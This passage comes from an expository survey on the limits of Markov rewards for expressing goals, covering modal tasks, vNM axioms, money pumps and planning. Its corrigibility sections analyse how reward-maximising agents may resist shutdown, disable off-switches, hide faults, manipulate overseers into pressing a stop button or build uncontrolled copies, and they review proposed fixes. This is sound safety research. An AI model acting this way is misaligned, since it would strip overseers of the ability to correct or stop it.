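An instruction like "you should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, so the agent can satisfy it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them by a reward R(s, a, τ) that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities τ as well as on the state and action.

Suppose a robot can leave a room through a door. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot's instructions allow it to leave in the first building but not in the second, so a penalty for being outside is right for the second building but wrong for the first.

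In any single environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal one because τ is fixed. But no ordinary reward works in all environments, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on τ. Markov rewards can therefore express modal tasks by the test of Subramani and colleagues, which allows a new specification for each environment. Skalse and Abate reply that someone would first have to work out every state from which the start is reachable, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. This is a serious practical problem, but a weaker result than the ones on several aims and on risk.

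### What the agent would have done

Some goals concern what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. For example, someone with a stop button wants the machine to stop if they press it, and wants this to be true even on days when they don't press it.

An AI system is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate their decision. As Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation*, nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid correction, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it.

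In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) analysed a small model of the problem. An episode lasts ten steps, and only the final state carries a reward. At the start, the agent can disable its correction mechanism and then move freely between states A, B and C. Otherwise, humans correct it, and it ends up in A whatever it does. The four possible outcomes are therefore A after correction, and A, B or C without it.

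Suppose the reward may treat "A after correction" differently from "A without correction". With three places to go, there are then four outcomes, and the agent strictly prefers to allow correction only if "A after correction" has the highest reward. Across all the ways to assign any four reward values to these outcomes, this happens in at most a quarter of the assignments. With n places, the share is at most 1/(n + 1). If the reward depends only on the place and no places tie, A is the best place in at most a third of assignments. Even then, the agent has no reason to prefer correction, since it could disable the mechanism and walk to A for the same reward.

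People usually want to be able to send the agent to A, B or C, depending on what they decide later. If the reward depends only on the place, the agent would have to strictly prefer being sent to C over choosing freely among the three. This is impossible, because the agent could also choose C freely. If it only has to be indifferent, the reward must be the same everywhere.

A reward that ranks every outcome in which humans correct the agent above every outcome in which they don't makes the agent accept correction. But if the humans aren't planning to correct the agent, the same reward gives it a reason to manipulate them into correcting it.

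In 2023 TurnTrout added a note calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats rewards as goals and assumes that real policies are optimal. Treating rewards as goals confuses the score used in training with the goal an agent pursues. We can still learn something from the model about an agent that does pursue a goal about final states.

### Coincidence and control

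A commenter on the post, tailcalled, argued that rewards on states and utilities over histories are both too narrow to express a goal like "Humans have control over the AI", because that goal depends on what would happen if the humans chose differently. A utility function over policies can express it, but tailcalled called this class "way way too general".

A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent finds a fault and either reports it or hides it. The human presses the stop button with probability 0.2 if the agent reports the fault, and never presses it if the agent hides the fault. If the human presses the button, the agent either stops or ignores it. A trajectory scores 1 if the agent finishes its work undisturbed, −10 if it ignores the button, and x if it stops when told to.

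An agent that reports the fault and would stop has an average score of 0.8 + 0.2x. An agent that hides the fault always scores 1. If x is below 1, hiding is better. If x is above 1, the agent gains from being stopped, so it would also gain from provoking the human into pressing the button. It has no preference only at x = 1. Whatever x is, an agent that hides the fault gets the same score whether or not it would have stopped.

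A step-by-step reward can subtract points for hiding or manipulation if somebody can list the actions that count as either, since the trajectory records the agent's actions. But whether a remark is manipulative often depends on what the listener would have done without it, which the trajectory does not record.

In *Stop button*, tailcalled proposes to score an agent on two imagined cases. The agent should stop if a human tries to press the button, and do its work well if no human does. If each case is worth one point, an agent that works well scores 2 if it would stop and 1 if it wouldn't, even if nobody ever presses the button. The agent gains nothing by hiding a fault, because that changes neither case. But a commenter pointed out that the agent could disconnect the button or build a copy of itself that isn't connected to it. The agent could then appear to stop while the work carried on.

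### Repairs that keep closer to ordinary rewards

In TurnTrout's model, the simplest repair is to give 0 to every history in which the agent disables the mechanism, and a positive reward for the final state in all others. A Markov reward can do the same by heavily penalizing the disabling action, so the model doesn't need a more general objective. The agent has no reason to seek correction, though manipulating the humans may still tie for the highest reward. TurnTrout calls this a ["hacky prohibition"]. Another commenter replied that such prohibitions may be what is needed, because corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods rather than its final state.

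The prohibition depends on someone knowing which actions disable the mechanism. Steven Byrnes avoids this in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* by having the agent score whole plans. Each plan gets one score for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", and the agent combines the two. No ranking of final states can replace the second score, because an agent that took control from humans and gave it back much later could reach the same final state as one that never took control.

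One worry is that such an agent would rewrite itself to drop the second score. Byrnes replies that a plan to do so would score badly on human control. How the agent should apply that concept in unfamiliar situations remains a hard open question, according to Byrnes. In the comments on the essay, tailcalled objected that a preference over trajectories could only favour pressing the button and stopping happening together, whereas people want one to cause the other. Byrnes answered that the intended concept of control does involve causes and counterfactuals. If so, the objective is no longer just a function of the trajectory. A commenter also noted that earlier papers on corrigibility had already defined their utilities over complete histories, so the move from final states to histories was not new.

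Hudson keeps an ordinary reward but calculates it differently. A goal counts as corrigible if, in every situation, the same actions would be optimal even if proper requests to update the goal were certain to have no effect. In the construction, the agent can reject updates without penalty. The reward for each action is the long-run value that action would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, whether or not it does. A small bonus breaks the tie in favor of accepting updates. The agent also has a discount factor of 0, so it maximizes only its next reward.

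Suppose an agent gets 10 for finishing a task and loses 1 if it unplugs the off-switch first, and the human is about to ask it to stop. The values below assume a bonus of 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed, ignore the request | 10 | 10 |
| Proceed, accept the request | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug, ignore the request | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug, accept the request | 9 | 9.5 |

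Under the original goal, the agent proceeds and ignores the request. If it couldn't ignore requests, it would unplug the switch. Under the transformed goal, it proceeds and accepts the request. Hudson proves that the transformation works for every goal that doesn't include preventing updates as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request arrives. The performance result assumes that the environment doesn't react to the agent's goal, apart from the chance of an update. If unplugging the switch had no downside for the agent, it would be indifferent between doing so and leaving the switch alone, so the method relies on giving interference a downside.

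The transformed reward depends on a state and an action, so it is a Markov reward. But calculating it requires the long-run value each action would have if the agent rejected updates, and this counterfactual value depends on the environment. The reward is therefore closer to a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense than to a fixed table of payoffs.

Hudson tested the method on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal only by crossing a tile that shut it down 90% of the time. The agent could ignore the shutdown or press a button in advance to disable the tile. With only the legitimate shutdown tile active, 92% of agents trained on the transformed reward accepted shutdown, compared with 8% of standard agents. Agents that had no option to ignore the shutdown pressed the disabling button in about 80% of runs. This fits the theory's prediction that blocking one form of resistance moves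 agents to another. These environments are tiny, and the method has not been tested in large language models. A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds that the transformed goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate scores. In order of priority, they cover deference to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that a lower-priority score cannot override a higher-priority one. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to longer interactions.

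### Putting the past into the state

The same objection applies to many of these impossibility results. Bowling and colleagues point out that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's original states. If the security robot's state also recorded which door it had checked first, a reward of 1 for checking the other door would solve the problem.

The objection is partly correct. But a Markov reward on states that record the past still gives each trajectory a number and averages those numbers over trajectories. Adding memory can therefore express only trajectory-level objectives, so it works for some of the examples but not all.

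| Goal | What to add to the state | Does a Markov reward then work? |
|---|---|---|
| Check both doors | The first choice | Yes |
| Always move in the same direction | The first move | Yes |
| Maximise the average square root of the return | The time and the return so far | Yes, if episodes have a fixed maximum length |
| Always be able to return to the start | A map of the environment | Yes, if somebody can supply the map |
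| Maximise the worst of several expected returns | No memory is enough | No |
| Respond well in a state that never occurs | No memory is enough | No |
| Stop if a human were to press the button | The agent's own policy | Only if the reward may depend on the policy |

For the square root, the reward at the end of the episode can be the square root of the recorded total, scaled up to cancel the discount. Without a limit on episode length, the total could take infinitely many values, and the environment would no longer be finite.

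The worst of several expected returns is a property of many runs taken together. Let p be the probability of L at A and q the probability of R at B, so the two expected returns are p and q. With q fixed at ½, the lower of the two is ½ for every p from ½ to 1, and 0 at p = 0. No trajectory-level objective can produce this pattern, for the same reason as in the threshold example. This goal is easy to confuse with maximising the average of the worse return in each run, for which memory would be enough.

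If nobody presses the stop button, a record of what happened doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a press. We could reward the agent for being in a state where it would stop if asked, but as tailcalled noticed, whether it is in such a state depends on its policy. So this is no longer a fixed reward on states that could be used to judge any policy.

Even where memory works, it can make learning harder. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ different histories of 20 steps, and a learner that treats each as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying rewards on the original states. Often a short summary of the history is enough, such as the robot's first door, but somebody has to know what to include. The agent's policies are also no longer stationary in the original environment, as with reward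 machines.

### How well people use goals and rewards

A formalism that can express a goal is of little use if people make mistakes writing it down. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested for such mistakes among people who were mostly new to AI. In the study, a goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the drop-off point", and a reward was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car.

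Fifteen participants watched videos of a behaviour in each of the three settings and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce it. About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that had been true only along the way, which a goal cannot express because it lists only what is true at the end. In the suitcase task, for example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end.

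The advantage of rewards disappeared when Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true. In that version, five participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another version, fifteen participants assigned points to facts without actions, and got 67% right with both methods. The scoring may also have favoured rewards in the main study. A goal had to match a list of correct facts to count as right, while a table of points counted if it could lead to the behaviour in the video, even if it also allowed other behaviour.

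Another fifteen participants saw a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos showed the behavior it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, which is not a significant difference. But writing rewards took longer, an average of 149 seconds compared with 82 for goals, and 87% of the participants who wrote both found goals easier. The study was small, and its environments were deterministic. No participant had to write down a goal that a Markov reward cannot express, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice when they had such a goal.

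## Whether rational preferences must reduce to a reward

One could accept that people have goals no Markov reward can express, but argue that such goals are irrational. The argument has three premises. First, an agent should care about policies only for the outcomes they produce. Second, its preferences between uncertain outcomes should satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, so that we can give each history a number and rank policies by the average of these numbers. Third, its preferences about the future should not depend on the past, so that we can split the number for a history into a reward for each step.

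### Judging policies by their outcomes

Bowling and colleagues take an outcome to be a finite history of observations and actions. A policy running in an environment produces a probability distribution over histories of each length n. They assume that an agent finds policy π₁ at least as good as π₂ exactly when, for all sufficiently large n, it finds π₁'s distribution over histories of length n at least as good as π₂'s.

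Two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities must then rank equally. This rules out preferences about what an agent would do in states that neither policy reaches, such as how it would respond if someone pressed a button that nobody presses. How much this rules out depends on the environment. If every policy visits every state, different stationary policies always produce different distributions over histories, so a policy-level objective loses nothing.

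Bowling and colleagues defend the assumption by asking what intelligence would be for without it. If a goal were just a list of approved actions, an agent could achieve it by carrying out the list, without having to work anything out. But the earlier goal of responding well to fires that the model leaves out is sensible, and it can be understood as a goal about outcomes in a world larger than the model. The assumption is therefore acceptable if the model includes everything that matters, and the modeller decides what to include.

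Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out a further difficulty, which is whether to judge a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis avoids the question by having the agent compare "prospects", each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from there, before any chance events are decided. A separate axiom makes the agent indifferent between prospects that generate the same random process.

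### Four axioms and a utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of choice under uncertainty in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means a chance p of facing lottery X and otherwise facing lottery Z. The four vNM axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
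- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

By the vNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. The function is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

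Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. We set the utility u to 1 for an apple and 0 for chocolate. By continuity, the agent finds a banana as good as some gamble between an apple and chocolate. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of an apple, a banana has utility 0.7. By independence, we can swap the banana for this gamble inside any lottery. A coin toss between a banana and chocolate is then as good as a 35% chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, so its utility is 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0.

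When the outcomes are histories, the theorem gives each history a utility and ranks policies by their average utility, which is a trajectory-level objective. The match is imperfect because Bowling and colleagues compare finite histories. The earlier objective ranks staying in a room for ever above any chance of leaving, and ranks all chances of leaving equally. But after n steps, an agent that leaves with probability α per step is still inside with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so any utility that is higher for having stayed so far gives a smaller α a higher average, instead of ranking them equally.

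Bowling and colleagues note that the four axioms already give a kind of reward for each transition, namely the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each one may depend on everything that has happened, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

### A condition on time

To get a reward on single transitions, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which transition t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom holds for a function γ, which gives each transition a number from 0 to 1, if for every transition t and all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

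1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B

and

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

In terms of utilities, this amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two possible futures therefore multiplies their difference in value by a factor, γ(t), that depends only on t. If γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't mind which one t delays.

Their theorem is that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 for each transition, such that

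- the empty history has utility 0;
- u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h) for every transition t and history h;
- the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when u(A) is at least u(B);
- the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its histories.

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. The main step of the proof is to let B be the empty history in the equation above, which gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A), and to call u(t) the reward. The preferences also determine the discount. If the history t has utility 10 and the history t·t has utility 19, then γ(t) is 0.9.

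This is slightly more general than a Markov reward with a single discount factor. A transition with γ(t) = 0 makes everything after it irrelevant, as at the end of an episode, and γ(t) = 1 everywhere gives a plain sum of rewards. Getting the usual constant discount requires the factor to be the same for every transition, a condition *Beyond Scalar Rewards* imposes.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a simpler condition called memorylessness. An agent that prefers one future to another must still prefer it after any past that leads to the same state. Together with the vNM axioms, memorylessness gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that, except for transitions after which nothing matters, memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) may be above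 1. Their axiom therefore mainly adds the upper limit on the discount.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give two stronger conditions. Under additivity, swapping one past for another doesn't change preferences even when the history is just one branch of a larger gamble, so the multiplier must be 1. Under path-obliviousness, only the first and last states matter, so the utility is a number for the last state minus a number for the first. This suits chess but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

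Pitis had earlier reached a similar result in a different way, assuming that preferences over prospects don't depend on the past. The main axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank plans the same way just before it acts and just after, before it sees the result. Horizon continuity adds that, as n grows, the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching.

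| Work | What the agent compares | Conditions added to vNM | What each step contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | States paired with policies | Ties between identical processes, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | Reward and a positive multiplier |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward and a positive multiplier |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Additivity | Reward only |
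| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward and a discount from 0 to 1 |

In Pitis's framework the multiplier may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier economists ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn.

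A varying discount makes a difference even in simple cases. Pitis imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that include a jump. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the values of those routes imply that the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. This happens because, under a fixed discount, the value lost by waiting one more step before a jump determines the reward for that step, and therefore the value of never jumping. No fixed discount below 1 can match all the values Pitis assigns, but a varying discount can.

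Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward that keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives it the right value in every state. Any errors are in how the reward ranks suboptimal policies, which still matters for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

### Trading in circles

The usual defence of the vNM axioms is that an agent who violates them can lose money through its own choices. Suppose an agent prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and starts with A and £100. It swaps A for C, then C for B, and then pays £1 to swap B for A, because it prefers each new item to the one it gives up. It now has A again, but only £99. After a hundred rounds it has A and no money.

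Gustafsson (2022) builds such "money pumps" in *Money-Pump Arguments* to show that the axioms are requirements of rationality. Writers on AI safety have used the same idea to predict that sophisticated AI systems won't throw away money or anything else they value, and so will behave as if they maximised expected utility. These writers have often cited "coherence theorems" in support.

The vNM theorem connects the axioms to a utility function, but it doesn't show that violating them leads to losses. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires a money pump argument, and every such argument assumes something about how the agent handles a series of offers.

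Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the prediction into two claims, that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable and that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and rejects both as stated. Bales also notes an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that no money pump establishes completeness for artificial agents. If it succeeds, this objection would be the most serious, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

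### Options that cannot be compared

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values can't be compared unless we specify in what respect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses Chang's work to question how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

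Someone can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose they have no preference between a violin and a telescope. If they are indifferent, adding £10 to the violin should make them prefer the violin with the money. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A money pump can exploit the gap. Suppose the agent starts with the violin and £10. It can swap both for the telescope, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It can then swap the telescope for the violin alone, which leaves it £10 poorer. But its preferences don't require it to accept both trades. It can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the violin and £10, it would refuse the violin alone. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive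 and it can foresee the offers.

Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against resolute choice, the strategy of sticking to a plan even when you would now prefer to abandon it. The rule is less demanding, because it only decides between options when the agent has no preference. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is just to model an AI's behaviour, not to find out how it really decides. Still, under the rule, whether the agent will swap the telescope for the violin depends on what it has already turned down, so a Markov reward on its current possessions alone cannot reproduce its choices.

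Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want AI agents to have gaps of this kind, with preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent should not give anything up to make a longer trajectory more likely, and so should not resist shutdown when resisting means giving something up. Theorems showing that agents will often have reasons to resist or cause shutdown assume complete preferences, which these agents lack.

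Researchers trained simple agents in small grids with coins to collect. In one grid, an episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short episode and one worth 3 in a long episode. It plays the same grid many times but can't tell the plays apart, and a coin earns less reward the more often the agent has already chosen that episode length. The best policy is to press the button half the time and collect the most valuable coin within reach either way. The agents learned to choose randomly between episode lengths and to collect coins effectively, with little extra training.

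Thornley and colleagues count random choice as a lack of preference. Suppose an agent prefers a long episode with a coin worth 2 to a long episode with a coin worth 1, but has no preference between either of these and a short episode with a coin worth 1. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because indifference is transitive, so the agent's preferences are incomplete. However, they trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. The training score was also an ordinary number, which ranks every policy. Training on a complete ranking can therefore favour behaviour that, by their definition, reveals incomplete preferences.

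*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* gives conditions under which a family of utility functions represents incomplete preferences. In the simplest version, an agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family assigns it a higher utility. Such preferences lie outside every class of objective considered so far, even the policy-level class, because an objective has to rank every pair of policies.

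*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people collect the data for aligning AI systems in a way that assumes preferences are complete. Raters usually have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable, so the resulting ranking is partly an effect of the questionnaire. Completeness makes objectives much easier to work with, but the case that rationality requires it is weak.

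### Caring about probabilities

Independence rules out the threshold objective, under which all policies that choose L with probability at least one half are equally good. Choosing L for sure and tossing a fair coin between L and R both meet the threshold, so they tie. Mixing each of them half and half with choosing R for sure gives L a 50% chance in the first case and a 25% chance in the second. Only the first mixture meets the threshold, but independence requires the two to tie. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of violation in objectives that maximise one average return while keeping another above a minimum.

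Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides between the two parts of a mixture, but hasn't revealed the result. If it landed on the shared part, the agent's choice makes no difference, so the agent should choose as it would have without the coin, in case it landed on the other part. An agent that chooses differently lets a possibility that did not happen change its preference.

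Someone who sets a threshold may care about how often something happens across many cases. Suppose 1,000 robots make the choice independently, and we want at least 500 to choose L. If we give utility 1 to every fleet record where this happens and 0 to the rest, the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. The fleet almost certainly succeeds if each robot chooses L with probability 0.6, and almost certainly fails if the probability is 0.4. Expected utility for the fleet is a poor match for the threshold only when the probability is close to 0.5. The apparent violation came from treating one robot's run as the whole outcome.

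Attitudes to risk are a harder case. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from each option, so holding both preferences violates independence.

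An agent can be cautious and still satisfy the axioms. Maximising the average square root of winnings satisfies independence, but maximising the average return minus three times the variance violates it. An agent with this second objective prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but scores a coin toss between 1 and 0 at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty as a violation of their condition on time, which more memory can repair. Memory can recover the best policy in their example, but it can't make the full ranking of policies satisfy independence.

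Independence is plausibly a requirement of rationality once the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. The modeller again decides what to include.

### Safety before everything else

An agent that puts safety strictly first prefers any safe option to one with even the slightest chance of catastrophe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that this preference violates continuity. Suppose the possible outcomes are £1,000, £1 and a catastrophe. Continuity requires some mixture of £1,000 and catastrophe to be exactly as good as £1. No such mixture exists, because the mixture is worse than £1 if it includes any chance of catastrophe and better than £1 if it includes none.

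The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that an agent still maximises expected utility without the continuity axiom, as long as it satisfies the other three, but each utility is then a list of numbers compared in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to decisions over time. If preferences are also memoryless, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor.

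No known money pump exploits agents that violate continuity. The closest example, which Bales takes from Gustafsson, is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a chance of catastrophe, whether that chance is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or any smaller number. The agent gets something it values for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, even if the payment seems excessive. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a modelling assumption that makes the theory simpler. In practice, if avoiding catastrophe had strict priority, the agent's lower priorities would hardly ever affect what it does, because almost every action changes the chance of catastrophe by some tiny amount.

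### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

Even if money pump arguments worked for every axiom, they would not show that AI systems will satisfy the axioms. Company boards survive fierce competition even though, as Bales points out, they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

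Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows them and can offer the right trades. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against lies. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail. Bales concludes that the pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real risk, but probably not all the way.

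### Goals about a whole history

The security robot that should check each door once has a trajectory-level objective, so its preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms, but they violate temporal γ-indifference. If the robot checks door L on the first round, checking R on the second is better than checking L again, and the reverse holds if it checks R first. Under the axiom, the difference in utility between the two second-round choices is multiplied by γ(L) in the first case and γ(R) in the second. Neither factor can be negative, so the preference cannot reverse.

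The robot is not irrational. It can plan to check the right door after the left one and then do so, which is all that dynamic consistency requires, and no one makes money by exploiting its preferences.

Recording the first door in the state removes the violation, and Pitis shows how to add such memory in general. His method groups together all histories that end in the same state and lead the agent to rank its future options in the same way, then treats each group as a new state. The agent's preferences then no longer depend on anything before the current state. However, there may be infinitely many groups, even if the original environment had only a few states. Whether preferences are memoryless therefore depends partly on how the modeller describes the state and how much memory the agent can have.

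### What the axioms leave of the reward hypothesis

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* accepts the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues give as conditions for the reward hypothesis. It grants that "dogma" is too harsh a word for a hypothesis that led to many of the field's best results. But writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, so anyone who does this should ask whether the axioms are appropriate for that goal. The paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

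Transitivity is the most plausible requirement of rationality among the five axioms, followed by independence. Completeness, continuity and temporal γ-indifference are better seen as modelling choices, as is the assumption that only outcomes matter. A rational agent could therefore have an objective that no Markov reward expresses. Even an agent that satisfies every vNM axiom may have an objective that depends on the whole history.

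## What planning loses when the objective has no structure

Planning means finding a good policy when both the environment and the objective are known. If the objective is an arbitrary function of the policy, a planner can only try policies one at a time. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Any policy the planner hasn't tried could be the best, because knowing one policy's value doesn't help predict another's.

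A Markov reward in a finite environment makes this search unnecessary. It guarantees that a best policy exists, that some best policy is deterministic, that the agent needs to know only the current state to choose well, and that it can plan backwards from the end and still agree with its plan later. More general objectives can break each of these guarantees.

### Planning backwards

Under a Markov reward, the return from any step is the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. Let V(s) be the highest expected return an agent can get starting from state s. Then

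V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, and the methods that solve it go by the name of dynamic programming. In the two-choice example, the planner starts at B, where R pays 2 and L pays 0, so V(B) = 2. At A, L pays 1 and R pays 0, so V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is the return of LR, and the planner found it without comparing whole policies.

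If the task never ends, the planner can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps reduce that error to less than 0.003% of its original size. In the environment with 20 states, the planner evaluates 4,000 actions over those sweeps instead of a million policies.

Planning backwards works because the planner only adds earlier rewards to possible futures and mixes them with other futures by chance. Under expected return, neither step can reverse the ranking of two futures. The best plan from the start therefore contains a best plan from every state it might reach, so the agent never has a reason to change plans on the way.

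The security robot that should check each door once has no such recursion. The value of B depends on which door the robot checked at A, so the planner can't compute it first. Suppose a fault makes the robot check the wrong door at A one time in ten. The best stationary policy then succeeds 90% of the time, while a robot that remembers its first door always succeeds.

Memory restores the recursion for the robot, but not for every objective. Suppose an agent has one dose of medicine for two villages, and its objective is to maximize the lower of the two villages' chances of getting it. Its best plan is to toss a coin, which gives each village a chance of ½. If the coin picks the northern village and the agent then applies the same objective to what lies ahead, going north gives the southern village no chance, so the agent prefers to toss again. The same happens after every toss, and the medicine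 never arrives. Recording the result doesn't help, because the reason for going north is the chance the southern village had before the toss. The agent can carry out its plan only if it keeps counting that earlier chance.

### When the best policy is random

The Bellman equation takes the largest action value in each state. A policy that randomises gets an average of these values, which can't exceed the largest. This is the step-by-step version of the earlier geometric fact that a linear function on the occupancy polytope has a maximum at a corner.

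A curved function can peak between the corners. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) studies an objective that takes the expected return and subtracts a penalty for differing from a reference policy. If the reference policy picks all actions with equal probability, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. The temperature τ sets the penalty's weight. For any τ above 0, there is exactly one best policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(q/τ), where q is the action's long-run value under the penalised objective.

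In the two-choice example with τ = 1, the best policy picks L at A with probability 0.73 and R at B with probability 0.88. With τ = 0.1, it picks L at A with probability 0.99995. The best policy never becomes deterministic. However, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in finite environments, under a mild condition, it approaches a best policy for the unpenalised reward as τ falls to 0.

The agent can still plan backwards, using a "soft" Bellman equation that replaces the largest q with τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(q/τ). With τ = 1, this gives V(B) = log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.43 and V(A) = 1.91. The recursion still works because the penalty is applied separately in each state, so it adds up over time as rewards do.

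Convex reinforcement learning often gives a policy a bonus for spreading its visits evenly over states. The value of visiting one state then depends on how often the policy visits the others, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* notes that dynamic programming no longer applies.

### Goals with no best policy

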